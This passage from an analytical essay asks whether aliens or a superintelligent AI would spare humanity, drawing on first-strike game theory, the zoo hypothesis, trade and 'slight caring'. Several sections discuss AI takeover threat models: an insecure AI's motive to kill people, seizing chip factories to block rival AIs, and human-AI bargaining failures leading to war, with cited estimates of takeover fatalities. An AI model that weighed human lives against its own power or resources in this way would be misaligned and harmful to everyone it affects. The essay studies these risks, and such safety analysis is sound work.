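m / (m + a(n − 1))

Here n is the number of steps after the first, and a is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks.

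In one example, the agent knows that its neighbour will attack at every later step, with a 99 percent chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent's own strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying the neighbour. With a = 0.9 and two later steps, the agent will on average be alive at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. The difference is 0.722, so the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or about 44.5 percent. The threshold falls to 39.8 percent with six later steps and 3.9 percent with two hundred. So the case for attacking even a known aggressor depends on what the agent assumes about civilisations it has never seen.

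A civilisation above the threshold could have a reason to hold back, such as a belief that unseen civilisations protect anyone who holds back and attack anyone who strikes. If it had evidence against that belief, it could still reasonably strike. Dam also shows that unseen civilisations could sometimes make striking the better choice. If a strike attracts a weak attacker, a stronger one may think the striker is slightly less likely to still be alive and attack somebody else. In Dam's example, a civilisation that strikes is alive at the start of 4.87 of seven steps on average, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

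Civilisations that see a dangerous neighbour may hold back from punishing or removing it, since each would prefer that another took the risk. Dam notes that in 2026 Navarro and Pereau applied this problem, known as the volunteer's dilemma, to first strikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each civilisation would gain ten times as much from the danger's removal as it would lose by striking. In the standard version of the game, each chooses at random whether to strike, using the odds that are best for it given what the others do. With two civilisations, both fail to act 1 percent of the time. With ten, each strikes only about 23 percent of the time, and nobody acts in about 8 percent of cases. Having more civilisations therefore makes each one less likely to strike, but the dangerous one would still usually be destroyed.

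Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, reach a more comforting conclusion about a universe with many civilisations. If we found one civilisation close to us, we should infer that there are many others we have not seen. Those others have evidently not destroyed the one we found, so something may be keeping them from attacking. Two civilisations that both believed this would have less reason to fear each other. Jebari and Asker do not say what that something is.

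### The next superintelligence

On Earth, the unverified stranger could be a superintelligence, and we would be the civilisation that might soon produce a dangerous new technology. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which could rival the first even if humans alone could not. He thinks it would be easier to kill us than to build everything in a way that could withstand an unknown rival. In a footnote he adds that killing us would also be easier than monitoring people who were trying to evade surveillance.

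A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little more energy than the humans themselves, and less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The guards would be copies of machines that the AI already used everywhere else. The earlier estimate for watching everyone on Earth was far less than a trillionth of the Sun's output, so the AI could assign many guards to each person. Christiano likewise thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

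This reply is convincing for an AI that already controls the solar system, but not for one that has only just taken power and has to run its guards on ordinary power stations. The newer AI might find it easier to guard equipment than people. Building a superintelligence with today's methods would require huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. If the AI seized the chip factories and data centres, it could prevent a rival without killing anyone. It might still worry that people would find a method that needed much less equipment, or that somebody had hidden some chips.

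Soares is right that an indifferent AI would have a reason to stop us from building a rival, but it would not necessarily have to kill us to do so. If killing us took even slightly less effort than guarding us, a completely indifferent AI would kill us. The fact that guarding us takes little effort would matter only if the AI had some other reason, however weak, to keep us alive.

### Why a weak AI may be more dangerous than a secure one

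A very powerful AI might be less dangerous to us than a weaker one, because it would have less to fear from us. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has taken over and sees a 5 percent chance that people will regain control. Killing most of them could reduce this to 1 percent, which would be worth 4 percent of everything the AI hopes to achieve. A secure AI that sees only a one in a billion chance of losing control could gain at most a billionth by killing everybody. If each AI would give up a millionth of its resources to avoid the killing, only the secure one would spare us.

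*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly argues that less powerful AIs would find it harder to be confident of success without killing many people, and might kill more afterwards to keep power. Failed takeover attempts could also cause mass deaths. If there were many separate rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one had something to gain from starting a pandemic.

The post's rough guess is that if industrial growth after a takeover does not cause extinction, the struggle for power would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The post is presented as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, so these numbers are one person's judgment. An AI might benefit from killing fewer people, since it could need human allies during the takeover.

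A weak AI would depend on people to keep its computers running and would probably lose a war against them. The motive to kill is therefore greatest for an AI that could win but did not yet feel safe. Competition between AIs would prolong this stage, because each might fear that a rival would use people against it. Soares doubts it would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage fairly quickly.

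### Why bargaining could fail

In this dangerous middle period, an AI and humanity would both have a lot to lose from a war, so they should want to make a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) examines why they might fail to make one. He considers AIs with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. He leaves out much stronger AIs because they would have no more need to negotiate with us than a person stepping on an anthill has to negotiate with the ants.

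Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed to explain why states fight even though war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose that two sides, A and B, dispute some resources with a total value of 1. A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and the war would destroy a share d. A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both therefore prefer peace if A's share lies between

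p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

Goldstein's paper misstates the upper limit, but this does not affect his argument. The gap between the two limits is always d, the share of resources war would destroy, because avoiding war saves exactly that share. If an AI had a 30 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, both sides would do better under any deal that gave the AI between 24 and 44 percent than they would by fighting.

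The deal can fail if the AI and humans disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, while humans still think it has a 30 percent chance. The AI will demand at least 48 percent, but humans will offer no more than 44 percent. With these costs of war, no deal is possible if the AI's estimate of its chances is more than 25 percentage points higher than the humans' estimate.

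Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. Humans and AIs have no previous wars to learn from, and an AI's test score is a poor guide to how well it would fight. Each side might also bluff. Humans might be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AIs as tools, while an AI might analyse the same evidence very differently. Some of these problems would affect both sides equally, though, and shared uncertainty doesn't prevent a deal. An AI could also show people what it can do, whereas a distant civilisation could hardly do so without frightening us.

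A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds but expect them to change. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 30 percent now but will soon be 80 percent. Humans can expect 56 percent of the resources if they fight now. If they wait, the AI will not have to leave them more than 36 percent once the odds have changed. The AI could offer them everything until then, but even this would not compensate them if the period after the change mattered more than 2.2 times as much as the period before it. Humans would then have a reason to attack before the odds changed, and the AI would have a reason to attack first.

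The dark forest's premise about technology applies here too, but humans are the side that fears a rising rival. Goldstein expects AIs to gain power as developers use more data and computation, and as AIs help to improve themselves. Sudden gains are more dangerous than gradual ones because they leave less time to renegotiate. Some disputes are also about power itself. If humans asked an AI to accept an off-switch, agreeing would make the AI weaker, and it could not be sure that humans would keep any promise they made in return.

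Goldstein's remaining concern is that a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or avoid poison gas because each expects the other to do the same. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, while the restrained side gets nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Humans and AIs might struggle to be that confident in each other, because an AI may have no civilians or cities for us to spare in exchange for ours, and its data centres may be inside our cities.

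He suggests several ways to make war less likely. Governments could invest in better measurements of what AIs can do, limit how quickly AIs improve, and increase trade with them. They could give AIs political rights or even a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. Limiting improvement would most directly address the changing odds, but AIs that wanted to become more capable would have a reason to resist it. People would therefore have to impose the limit while they were still clearly stronger.

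## Would they find us worth studying or trading with?

An advanced mind that destroyed us out of fear would lose anything it could have learned from us or gained by trading with us. Lane weighs fear against knowledge in what he calls the dual-goals hypothesis. He expects every civilisation to have the goals of protecting itself and gathering resources. For a civilisation that can reach other stars, protecting itself would mean ending threats from other civilisations, and gathering resources would mostly mean gathering information.

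### Why they might watch in secret

Information is the one resource that takes little energy to move between stars. Moving a kilogram of metal requires a ship, but a probe can study a plant, compress the data and send it home by radio or laser.

Aliens could also learn a great deal from an inhabited planet. Lane argues that life and its environment shape each other, so planets will differ widely in their biology, culture and technology, and even a backward one could supply something new. His example is Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds clung to his socks and coat. On a planet without hooked seeds, people might never think of it. Our art and music might appeal to aliens who have nothing like them. Our history could also help them work out how civilisations usually develop, and so predict what a more dangerous one would do.

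Lane imagines two groups in an alien civilisation. The Defenders care most about survival, while the Explorers want knowledge. The Defenders would veto any greeting, because a reply could help strangers find their home, but both groups would want to spy on us. The spying would work better in secret, just as knowing your opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors helps only if they don't know that you know. If we discovered the spies, we might block them, demand knowledge in return or try to trace where they came from. We might also imitate the aliens, which would leave them less to learn from us.

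They could watch us for a long time. Lane compares this to Jane Goodall's sixty-year study of chimpanzees, and thinks a 2,000-year study might seem very brief to an old civilisation. Nielsen (2015) notes in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* that our civilisation's 10,000 years would be 1 percent of the lifetime of a million-year-old civilisation.

### Five million years to place the probes

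Lane estimates how long a civilisation would take to put watchers throughout the galaxy. He assumes that it starts near the centre of the galaxy's disc of stars, which is about 100,000 light-years across, and sends out probes that copy themselves. If the probes spread at an average of 1 percent of the speed of light, including the time they spend making copies, they would reach the edge of the disc, 50,000 light-years away, in about 5 million years.

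In Lane's example, the civilisation launches 50 probes, each probe builds ten more, and each one watches the stars within 100 light-years of it. He thinks three rounds of copying would fill the disc, but they would produce only about 55,000 probes. Even a flat disc of that size has room for about 200,000 such regions side by side, so the plan needs at least one more round. That round would add little to the total time if a probe could copy itself within a few thousand years.

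The assumptions about speed and copying matter much more. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites a 1980 calculation by the physicist Frank Tipler that self-copying probes would need between 4 million and 300 million years, depending on their speed, so Lane's figure is near the fast end. According to *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009), even 300 million years is too optimistic because the probes would consume so much material. Probes that could not copy themselves would be far slower. In that paper's simulations, eight of them took about 3 billion years to explore a quarter of the galaxy.

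A civilisation billions of years older than ours could spare even a few hundred million years. Lane's Defenders might worry more about losing control of the probes. The astronomer Christopher Chyba has suggested that self-copying probes could evolve to prey on one another, and a civilisation that feared unknown rivals might hesitate to build probes that could become rivals too.

Once in place, each probe would survey the planets around it and send smaller probes to the promising ones, ideally before a technological species appeared. Signs of seasonal farming would be an early warning, and industry a later one. The probes would have to make their own decisions. Earth is about 26,000 light-years from the centre of the galaxy, so a probe here that asked the centre for instructions would wait about 52,000 years for an answer.

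### When the watching would end

Lane expects the probes to study a planet for as long as it is safe. Once the danger from its inhabitants outweighs the value of what they can teach, the civilisation ends the threat. We can express this as a simple rule. The civilisation should keep watching for another year only if

v > h × L

Here v is the value of what the civilisation expects to learn that year, h is the chance that waiting a year lets the planet do it serious harm, and L is how much it would then lose. Suppose v is a trillionth of everything the civilisation values. If it could lose everything, it should stop watching once h exceeds one in a trillion. The limit rises to one in ten billion if it could lose only 1 percent.

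This rule creates a tension in the hypothesis. Lane expects an old civilisation to value its survival enormously, and compares its attitude to that of the American vice-president Dick Cheney, who said that a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon had to be treated as a certainty. A civilisation that cautious would have a very low limit and might remove us long before we built a radio. It could safely wait only if its probes could stop us almost instantly at any stage of our development. Lane does argue that probes already near a planet could react much faster if they had the authority to act.

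He also thinks that progress in AI is rapidly bringing us closer to looking dangerous. Lane suggests that the biosphere may contain as much information as human culture does, so a civilisation that valued this information might end the threat by removing only humans and continue studying other species.

### The zoo hypothesis

The idea that aliens are watching us without making contact is older than Lane's paper. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent aliens may be almost everywhere but have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. He reasoned from human history that advanced civilisations would destroy, tame or absorb most of the less advanced ones, so the most advanced would be in control. But people also create nature reserves and leave some isolated tribes alone. According to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis*,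 the animals in a perfect zoo would not know they had keepers.

Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, argued that fusion-powered ships could travel at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a civilisation could spread through the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so they concluded that the galaxy must be either nearly empty of technological civilisations or extensively colonised. If it is colonised, the colonists must have some reason for not contacting us openly.

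Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, quotes a possible reason from Kuiper and Morris for a superior civilisation not to give us access to everything it knew. Doing so would "abort" our further development. We would have little left to discover for ourselves, and Ball said he would rather do research than be a "perpetual pupil". Stopping our development would also deprive the aliens of new ideas, which the astronomer Robert Rood thought were the only thing we could offer them, as Michaud (2015) reports in *The Prime Directive*.

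Contact would spoil some studies more than others. Aliens might want to know, for example, how many civilisations survive the invention of nuclear weapons. A hundred civilisations that faced the problem unaided would give them a hundred independent results. If the aliens had advised all hundred, they would mainly learn how well their advice worked. But contact would do little to spoil a study of our geology, and it might help them understand our languages.

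Aliens who wanted to learn about us might still interfere with us, just as scientists often give diseases to the mice they study. Two of Ball's ten possible answers to "Where is everybody?" are that aliens occasionally dabble in our affairs and that they treat us as a laboratory experiment. He put both outside science, because we could no longer trust our observations if somebody were interfering with them, but added that this does not make either idea wrong.

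### Could they keep the zoo closed?

The zoo hypothesis requires every civilisation that could reach us to stay hidden. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) points out that a single civilisation could break the agreement. The first civilisation might avoid this by guiding all later ones towards a common culture. According to *Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory paper, Kuiper and Morris gave a simpler answer, that only the civilisation controlling our part of the galaxy would need to follow the rule. Clifford Singer, who had worked on the probabilities of galactic colonisation, took this reply seriously but doubted that any civilisation would follow the rule continuously for a billion years.

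Lane avoids the problem by assuming that only one advanced civilisation is active in a region at a time. He thinks any civilisation that replaced it would behave the same way because it would have the same instrumental goals. But those goals don't determine behaviour that closely. Two civilisations might both want safety and knowledge, but one might watch us for a thousand years while the other removed us at once because it valued safety slightly more.

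Peru has had trouble enforcing a much smaller version of the rule. Its policy, as Michaud describes it, is to avoid contact with isolated tribes in the Amazon and keep intruders out of their reserves. Tour operators sold tickets for "human safaris" anyway. Some members of one tribe stood on the river bank in view of passing boats, while others raided a village for supplies and killed two people. An advanced mind could police its borders better, but it might also have to stop us from approaching others.

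Peru's policy also differs from Lane's hypothesis in its purpose. The government wants to protect the tribes for their own sake, whether or not anyone learns from them. A civilisation that protected us only for information would have no reason to continue once it had learned enough.

Another objection to the zoo hypothesis is that aliens would have had no reason to hide when they arrived. According to *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019), the hypothesis treats humans as the centre of attention, although Earth would have been interesting long before we existed. Visitors would therefore have spread through the solar system by the time we appeared, and we would see them. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) makes the same objection, that hiding from "microbes, dinosaurs, fish, and trees" would have been pointless.

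The objection works well against aliens who came only to study dinosaurs. It is weaker against Lane's civilisation, which would hide from the beginning because it feared other spacefaring civilisations and expected that a technological species might one day evolve here. Visitors who had not hidden could also have started removing their equipment when they saw the first farms, which would have given them thousands of years before anyone on Earth built a telescope.

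Ball called it likely that aliens know about us and ignore us, but said this idea was very unpopular because people like to feel important. Kuiper and Morris also suggested that aliens might be ignoring us rather than deliberately avoiding us.

### Would they be curious?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could form and test theories about the world without feeling curious about it, just as a chess program wins without any of the dedication that helps a human player. They are responding to people who think a superintelligence would spare us because it would find us fascinating. Their response, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligence.

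Lane thinks curiosity is harder to do without. He cites the view that seeking information with no obvious use is "indispensable" to any complex system that has to survive in the real world, because nobody can predict which discoveries will matter.

These positions are closer than they look. A drug company may test thousands of compounds because a few will probably be useful, without finding any of them fascinating. A superintelligence could explore for the same reason, which would be enough to support much of Lane's argument. But the company stops testing when it no longer expects to profit, while a person who loves chemistry might carry on. An advanced mind without curiosity would likewise stop studying us once it expected to learn nothing more useful.

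Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI that valued interesting things could find more interesting uses for our matter and energy. An AI that liked studying minds, for example, could build new ones, and humans would almost certainly not be the most fascinating minds possible. If it did find something like humans the most fascinating, they expect the outcome to be horrible, much as people fascinated by butterflies have pinned many of them to boards.

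This reply is strongest for a superintelligence built on Earth, which would have other uses for the planet. A distant civilisation that did not want our land or sunlight could build fascinating minds at home and also use probes to watch us.

History also gives little reason to expect that they would be curious about us. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?* that archaeology is very unusual even among human civilisations. All of them study texts from the past, but he knows of only two serious traditions of studying ancient sites or objects before modern Western archaeology. The Neo-Babylonians of the sixth century BC excavated ruined temples to rebuild them exactly, and scholars in Song dynasty China studied ancient bronze vessels to revive old rituals. Both traditions had narrow religious aims and died out.

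Landau-Taylor thinks that what a civilisation studies depends mainly on its values, and that these societies were not simply too poor to do more. The Aztecs had no wheel but maintained a huge royal zoo. The much richer Spanish who conquered them discontinued it, and Mexico did not have another zoo until 1924. He also expects future civilisations to gain little useful technology from digging up ours, because their own technology will be better.

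Lane's examples are all human, and they concern the remains of dead societies rather than living ones that might become dangerous. Spying on rivals is much more common. He notes that it arose independently many times in human history and that powerful countries routinely spy on weak ones. So his prediction that an advanced civilisation would check whether we were a threat is better supported than his prediction that it would want our music.

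### Would records be enough?

An advanced mind that wanted to know about humans might not need to keep us alive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its own history could preserve our brains, or store a digital file of how our atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run simulated humans under controlled conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think most of these outcomes would be happy.

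An advanced mind could probably store a record of every human brain. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. At ten bytes per connection, a record of 8 billion brains would need about 8 × 10²⁴ bytes. DNA can in theory hold about 4.5 × 10²⁰ bytes per gram, so the whole record would weigh less than 20 kilograms. Nobody knows whether such a record would be enough to recreate a person, and scanning everyone would be much harder than storing the results.

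The mind still could not learn from past records what we would do next, which is why Lane compares an inhabited planet to an oil well that keeps producing. It might learn some of this from simulations, running the same century thousands of times with small changes. But a simulation can only reflect what its builder has put into it, while a real planet can produce something the builder didn't know enough to include, such as a new virus or a new kind of music.

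Whether our value as a source of knowledge would save us depends on what else the mind could do with the planet. A distant civilisation with no use for Earth would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone, so even a little new information would be reason enough to do so. A superintelligence built here would already have most of our books, films and scientific data. To spare us for the sake of knowledge, it would have to value what we might still produce more than the power stations and computers it could build in our place.

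### What comparative advantage proves

Trade could give an advanced mind a reason to want us alive and working. The usual argument relies on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Trade can benefit even a side that is better at everything, because each side can specialise in the goods it gives up least to produce.

In this invented example, an AI and a human workshop can each spend a day making batteries or lenses.

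| | Batteries in a day | Or lenses in a day | What one lens costs to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 batteries |
| Human workshop | 1 | 4 | A quarter of a battery |

The AI is better at both, but it gives up two batteries for every lens it makes, while the workshop gives up only a quarter of one. Suppose they agree on a price of one battery per lens. The workshop makes four lenses in a day and sells them for four batteries, when it could have made only one battery itself. The AI gets the lenses for four batteries instead of the eight it would have given up by making them. Any price between a quarter of a battery and two batteries would leave both better off than without trade.

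The principle of comparative advantage assumes that each side keeps its land and its freedom, and it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky raised the same objection in his essay on sunlight, where he argued that comparative advantage does not mean a superintelligence would always gain more by trading with us than by taking what we have.

### When taking pays better than trading

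To include that possibility, we have to count the land and energy that the workers use for their homes, food and workshop. Suppose the AI could use that land and energy to make ten more batteries a day. Trading with the workshop saves it only four. The workers could lower their price, but if they need two batteries a day to buy food, the most they can save the AI is six. At any price the workers could survive on, the AI would gain more by taking their land and energy than by trading.

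The AI would also have to make some effort to remove them. It gains by displacing the workers if

R > T + C

R is what the workers' land and energy would yield if the AI took them, T is what the AI gains from trading with the workers, and C is the effort of removing them, spread over the time it would hold the land. If C is five batteries a day and a lens costs one battery, the AI still gains by taking the land, since R is 10 and T + C is only 4 + 5. If the workers halve their price, they earn only enough to eat, but T rises to 6 and the AI does better to leave them where they are, because 10 is less than 6 + 5.

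Soares argues that an AI could rearrange our matter into a better trading partner, which would make R larger. With the resources it took, the AI could build a machine that made more lenses than the workshop did. The atoms in our bodies would contribute very little, so the argument is more convincing when it includes the land and energy that keep us alive.

For trade with us to be worthwhile, a person's work might have to be worth more than the electricity that solar panels could produce on the land used to feed them. At the wheat yields given earlier, feeding one person takes about a fifteenth of a hectare, where panels could produce about 3.3 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $8 worth of electricity a day, less than an hour's pay in many rich countries. Most people there do work worth far more than that now. But if machines could match a human brain using the same 20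 watts, those panels could run more than 160 of them, and it is hard to see what one person could offer that 160 such machines could not.

### When trade would still protect us

Trade protects the weaker side as long as the value of what it offers, plus the effort of taking its land, exceeds the value of the land. People could therefore try to offer more, make their land harder to take, or stay out of places where the land is valuable.

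The weaker side would be safest if it offered something that the stronger side could neither make nor seize. Grace points out that AIs could talk to us, whereas people can't talk to ants, so we could at least discuss such an offer. Some buyers might want things because living humans made them, just as collectors pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy. But this requires a buyer who cares where things come from, and an AI that wanted only lenses would not care.

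Information is a poor thing to rely on in trade, because others can copy it without taking it away from us. Lane's aliens spy on us partly to avoid paying. We could charge for ideas we managed to keep secret, or for future ones that we would produce only if treated well. Even then, the buyer could not judge an idea before seeing it and might refuse to pay afterwards.

Taking our land would be hardest while an AI still depended on people to run its power stations and factories. Fighting the owners of a factory may also damage what is inside it. Both reasons not to take our property by force would weaken as the AI built its own industry. A government strong enough to enforce property rights could make taking land unprofitable for longer, and people could then live on what they owned even if nobody wanted their work. Those rights would need to last even after AIs became stronger than the government.

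For a distant civilisation, R might be close to zero, because it would gain little from a farm on a planet around another star. But T would also be small. Neither side could ship goods economically, so they would have to exchange information, and each might wait centuries to find out whether the other had kept its promise. If the aliens taught us their science in exchange for our ideas, our ideas would lose their originality.

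## Would they care about us, and how little caring would be enough?

Trade and curiosity protect us only while we have something to offer. A mind that cared about us for our own sake would want us to survive even after we were no longer useful to it. Many people expect any advanced mind to care in this way because they think great intelligence brings kindness. A more modest hope is that an advanced mind would care about us very slightly, and that this would be enough because sparing us would take so few of its resources.

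### Does intelligence bring kindness?

The astronomer Carl Sagan, among others, argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves before they can reach the stars. A species that invents nuclear weapons must learn to control its aggression or die, so any old civilisation we meet should be one that learned.

This filter would help, but it might let many aggressive civilisations through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of young civilisations are aggressive and only 1 percent of those survive, while half of the peaceful ones do. About 15 percent of the survivors would still be aggressive. The filter also tests how members of a civilisation treat one another, which may be a poor guide to how they treat strangers. Ants, for example, cooperate within their colony but fight neighbouring colonies. A civilisation controlled by a single mind would have no internal rivals to fight,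 so it could survive with any goals. And a superintelligence built on Earth would be too new to have passed the test.

Another argument is that if destroying a civilisation for a small gain is objectively wrong, a mind much cleverer than ours should discover this, just as it would discover mathematical truths.

The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Learning a new fact does not by itself give a mind a new goal. A skilled con artist knows that fraud is wrong and understands how it hurts people, and he uses this knowledge to choose his lies. A superintelligence could likewise know more about ethics than any philosopher and use that knowledge only to predict what humans will do.

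Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling at least some reluctance to do it. On their view, the con artist either does not really judge his act to be wrong or feels a reluctance that his greed overcomes. This gives us little protection, because a mind that felt no reluctance would not count as making moral judgements but could still plan just as well. Bostrom argued similarly, when he introduced the thesis, that even if moral truths move everyone who fully grasps them, a mind could be superb at planning but unable to grasp them fully.

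A mind moved by moral truth might not spare us either, because we don't know what that truth is. The best use of matter might be to support as many happy minds as possible. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for a second could instead perform 10³⁹ computing operations, as many as all of today's computers would perform in 3 billion years. A mind that wanted to run happy digital people might think it wrong to leave that matter to us.

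But the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that people don't pick an AI at random from those minds, because they train it on human writing and try to make it helpful. A third replied that developers grow these systems through a process they don't fully understand, and can only steer the behaviour they see. Both points are fair, but we can't get a probability from either.

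### Would it matter whether the mind is conscious?

In her Nautilus essay, Schneider worries that a mind without consciousness might see no value in ours. Most people recoil from killing a chimpanzee but not from eating an apple, which she attributes to the affinity we feel with other conscious creatures. She thinks the most intelligent systems may well lack consciousness. In humans it seems to accompany new tasks that need concentration, and a superintelligence might already have mastered everything, the way a driver masters a familiar road. Engineers might also avoid building conscious machines so that they couldn't be accused of slavery.

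Even a conscious machine might doubt that we are conscious. Schneider imagines it asking whether creatures made of our kind of material can be conscious, as philosophers now ask about machines made of silicon.

However, consciousness doesn't guarantee concern for others, nor is it required. Cats are presumably conscious, and they play with injured mice. A machine without experience could still have our survival among its final goals, just as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without feeling cold. Schneider's argument rules out only concern that comes from a mind's own experience. A mind could still acquire concern from its training or from the species that built it.

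### What it would cost to spare us

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. As shares of the world economy, those are about $100,000 and $100 a year. He argued that human societies would spend far more than $100 a year on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against our survival would decide whether the AI killed us.

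Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a similar figure in his 2025 post *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks the main burden of sparing people would be delay, because an AI expanding its industry at full speed would have to pause while it moved them into shelters. He guesses that this would probably take less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and would use up well under a billionth of the resources the AI could ever reach.

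We can check this figure. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a ship that left today at almost the speed of light could reach only the galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so

share lost per year ≈ 3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

With a month's delay, the AI would therefore lose about one part in 66 billion of what it could otherwise reach, and with a year's delay, about one part in 5.5 billion.

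The resources an AI would give up to spare us also depend on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one, which would still use under a billionth of its resources. Keeping people in shelters would use less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might use only about a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for us might therefore boil the oceans and keep humanity in shelters or as software. Greenblatt counts being scanned without consent as death, unless the person would accept it after thinking it over.

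*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes the better outcomes of this kind, in which humanity survives in comfort but never again controls more than a tiny part of the universe. The post compares the concern this requires to what humans might feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we would probably not want to die out if saving them were safe and took almost no effort. Its author admits in the discussion that a stingier AI could let everyone now alive die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

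### A share of the universe or a fixed price

A billionth of the universe is still enormous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, a month's delay loses the AI about 6 billion stars.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought this undermined the whole argument. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, he would not spend 1 percent of his money on apples. He would buy only peaches, unless he separately wanted variety. In the same way, an AI could prefer a world with humans in it and still prefer one more galaxy to us.

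The disagreement is about two kinds of concern. Let c be the share of its resources that an AI loses by sparing us, and R the total it could have. An AI that would give up a share s of whatever it has spares us if

s > c

An AI that puts a fixed price k on our survival spares us only if

k > c × R

The second AI becomes more dangerous as it discovers how much it could own. A reader of Greenblatt's post invented an example in which the AI loses 1 point for killing a human and gains 1,000 for using a star for its own purposes. Killing all 8 billion of us would then be as bad for it as giving up 8 million stars. The reader supposed that such an AI would slow its expansion to keep us alive. But at a loss of 6 billion stars a month, it would accept a delay of only about an hour.

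Greenblatt replied to the commenter that by slight caring he meant the first kind, a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources even after learning how much that share could achieve. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He accepts that a mind concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare us, since it would have no reason to favour the beings who were using the matter first. The commenter thought that being willing to give up a small share of one's resources fits how humans care, but is a poor description of AI systems trained by reward.

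Greenblatt's reply answers the objection but requires a stronger assumption. An AI's concern for us would survive the discovery of 4 billion galaxies only if it were a commitment to give us a share of its resources, or a rule such as "do not kill". Humans do follow such rules, but never against incentives that large. The share must also go to us in particular. Another commenter noted that an AI might care equally about a vast number of other things. If it gave a billionth of its resources to each of a billion causes, it would have nothing left for its main goals, so it would have to drop some of the causes.

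Slight caring of the right kind could still fail in practice. Greenblatt describes three ways this could happen and puts their combined chance at about 20 percent. First, an AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 10 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it nearly 1 percent of what it wanted, which is almost 9 million times as much as a billionth. Second, several AIs might be in a race where none could slow down without falling behind. Third, an AI might never get round to acting on its slight caring, as people and organisations rarely do a good job of things that matter to them only very slightly. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal.

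One commenter observed that an AI that also cared about other animals, such as whales and chimpanzees, would have to preserve whole ecosystems, which is much harder than building shelters for humans.

### Could an AI end up caring by default?

Even if sparing us would take few resources, Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care about us a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, which is to give an AI the goals its makers intend. He meant concern that would last however capable the AI became and however much it reflected on its goals. It is no easier to specify what an AI should care about when it only has to care a little.

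Soares developed this point in a later exchange with Christiano. An AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying the preferences of weaker beings might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived. It would also have to decide what a baby wants, and whether to let the baby grow up. Soares said he might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 turning them into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that was just as generous towards us could likewise change us all into beings we would not recognise as human.

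Christiano replied that ordinary kindness involves asking. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate the plan, most people try something else. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to learn that we do not want to die.

This is a good answer to the fear that a caring AI would kill us by mistake, but it is less convincing about slow change. As Soares pointed out, we might agree to each of a long series of improvements and end up as something we would have rejected at the start. The exchange made him think it slightly more likely that an AI with the wrong goals would keep humans around and warp them instead of killing them.

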